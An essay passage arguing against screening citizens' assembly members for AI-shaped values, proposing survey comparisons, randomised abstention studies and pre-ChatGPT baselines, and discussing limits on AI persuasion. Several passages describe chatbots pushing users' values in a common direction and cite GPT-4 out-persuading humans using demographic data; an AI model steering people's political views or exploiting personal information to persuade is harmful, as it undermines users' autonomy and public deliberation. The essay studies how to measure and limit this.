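Screening out people whose values AI has shaped would deny them a say because of how they learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of being able to speak for oneself, from an ideal that perhaps very few people reach. A plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because many philosophers tie equal political standing to it. A test strict enough to detect gradual influence by AI would require close to ideal autonomy, so many people who had never used a chatbot would also fail it.

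The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that denying the autonomy of people with particular religious, moral or political commitments implies that they have no authentic voice on the questions at issue, which prejudges a debate that a free society is supposed to have. This applies especially to screening for an assembly on what AI should value, because organisers would discount some of the answers before anyone had discussed them.

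The exclusion would also be selective, because organisers don't normally turn people away for taking their values from a church or a single newspaper. It would be especially unfair to some people, such as a man with poor sight who relies on a chatbot to read to him. Missing a seat may be less serious than losing a vote, since the lottery leaves out nearly everyone anyway, but screening would leave out the same kinds of people every time instead of choosing at random.

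A better reply from supporters of screening is that they want to detect whether a few AI systems are pushing people's values in the same direction, not to judge individuals. Churches and newspapers disagree with one another, so their influences partly cancel out, but AI use is more concentrated. According to Pew Research Center, 49% of American adults use chatbots, including 44% who use ChatGPT and 24% who use Gemini, so roughly nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT.

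Choosing an assembly's members by lot does not remove an influence that has shifted the whole public. Suppose that people's positions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 100 people drawn at random will usually be within four points of the public's average, and a larger group's average will usually be closer. But if AI has moved the whole public by five points, the assembly's expected average also moves by five points, whatever its size.

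This is a good reason to check whether assistants push users' values in a common direction, but not to exclude anyone. Organisers can do this by comparing groups, without deciding that any particular member's values are not her own. They could still miss other kinds of influence. If assistants pull users back towards values they held earlier, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model, people with different histories may move in different directions and the average might barely change.

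### Comparing groups

Organisers could fill seats in proportion to AI use as well as age. In the example, an assembly of 100 would have 40 younger heavy users, 10 younger light users, 20 older heavy users and 30 older light users. This would correct only for any difference in how often heavy users and other people accept invitations, and would not reduce AI's influence on anybody. Also balancing seats by which chatbot people use would be difficult in a small assembly, because ChatGPT is so widely used that few chatbot users use only other systems.

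An assembly is also too small for organisers to measure whether AI use has pushed its members' views in the same direction. If they compared its 60 heavy users with its 40 light users, the difference in support for a proposal would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each group. They could reach that many people with a separate survey that asks the assembly's questions.

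The survey should compare heavy and light users of the same age, because otherwise a generation gap could look like an effect of AI. The two groups would still differ in other ways, since people choose how much they use AI. Comparing users of different systems partly avoids this problem, because all of them chose to use AI. If two systems give different answers and each system's users lean towards its answers, AI influence becomes a more likely explanation, though people may also pick a system whose answers they like.

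A survey that compares users of different AI systems misses any influence the systems share. If system A moves its users by six points and system B moves its users by five points in the same direction, the survey will show a difference of only one point.

To find out which way a shared influence from AI would shift users' views, organisers could put the assembly's questions to the leading systems many times and record the answers. If the systems agree with one another and differ from people who rarely use AI, heavy users should lean towards the systems' answers. Organisers should publish that prediction before they look at the survey, so that nobody can fit the explanation to the result.

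Random assignment deals with the problem that people choose their own AI use. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's news consumption and political polarisation and increased their reported well-being. Researchers could similarly ask a random half of a group of volunteers to stop using chatbots for two months, then ask all of the volunteers the assembly's questions.

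A difference between the halves would be good evidence that recent AI use affects the answers. No difference could mean either that AI had no influence or that its influence had lasted through the two months. It is also hard to take away only one thing. In the Facebook study, people without Facebook also followed less news, which could have affected their politics too.

Value surveys from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 provide a baseline that a new experiment can't. On their own, they can help show that values have changed, but not that AI changed them, because much else has happened since 2022. They are more useful when the same people answer again. Suppose that people who later became heavy users averaged 50 on some scale in 2021 and average 56 now, while light users went from 48 to 51. The heavy users' average rose three points more. This calculation removes any constant difference between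 the groups, but not the effect of other changes in their lives, such as heavy users moving to cities more often.

The questions also have to stay the same, and Pew's change of wording shows how easy this is to get wrong. The baseline will become less useful over time. Someone who turned 18 in 2026 was about 14 when ChatGPT appeared, so no survey could have recorded her adult values before then.

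If these comparisons suggested that AI use had shifted users' answers in the same direction by, say, four points, organisers could subtract four points from a survey average, but not from a written recommendation. Subtracting would also mean overruling what people say they value based on an estimate. It would be better to publish the results for heavy and light users side by side, so that readers can see whether the recommendation depends on AI use.

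### Reducing the influence

Counter-arguments could reduce the influence itself, much as each side in a trial answers the other. Organisers could identify positions that the leading AI systems rarely take and invite people who hold them to argue for them. This can help a member who holds a view only because she has never heard the alternative. It will help less if a member interprets every new argument in light of what she already believes, as jurors exposed to publicity tend to do. Organisers would also have the power to decide which positions count as neglected, so they should explain publicly how they made that choice.

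Limits on how AI systems persuade would act long before anyone receives an invitation. A rule might forbid a chatbot from promoting a political position the user has not asked about, or from using personal information to make its case more persuasive. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time.

A ban on all influence would not be workable. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from earlier research that allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences under consideration. They expect that in practice it would often prevent the AI from acting. They would prefer to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, but a company would have to infer those preferences from what the person says and does.

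An assistant that never changed its user's mind could also do harm, by holding her to values that no longer suit her circumstances. Even well-designed limits could not undo any influence chatbots have already had on citizens who have used them for years.
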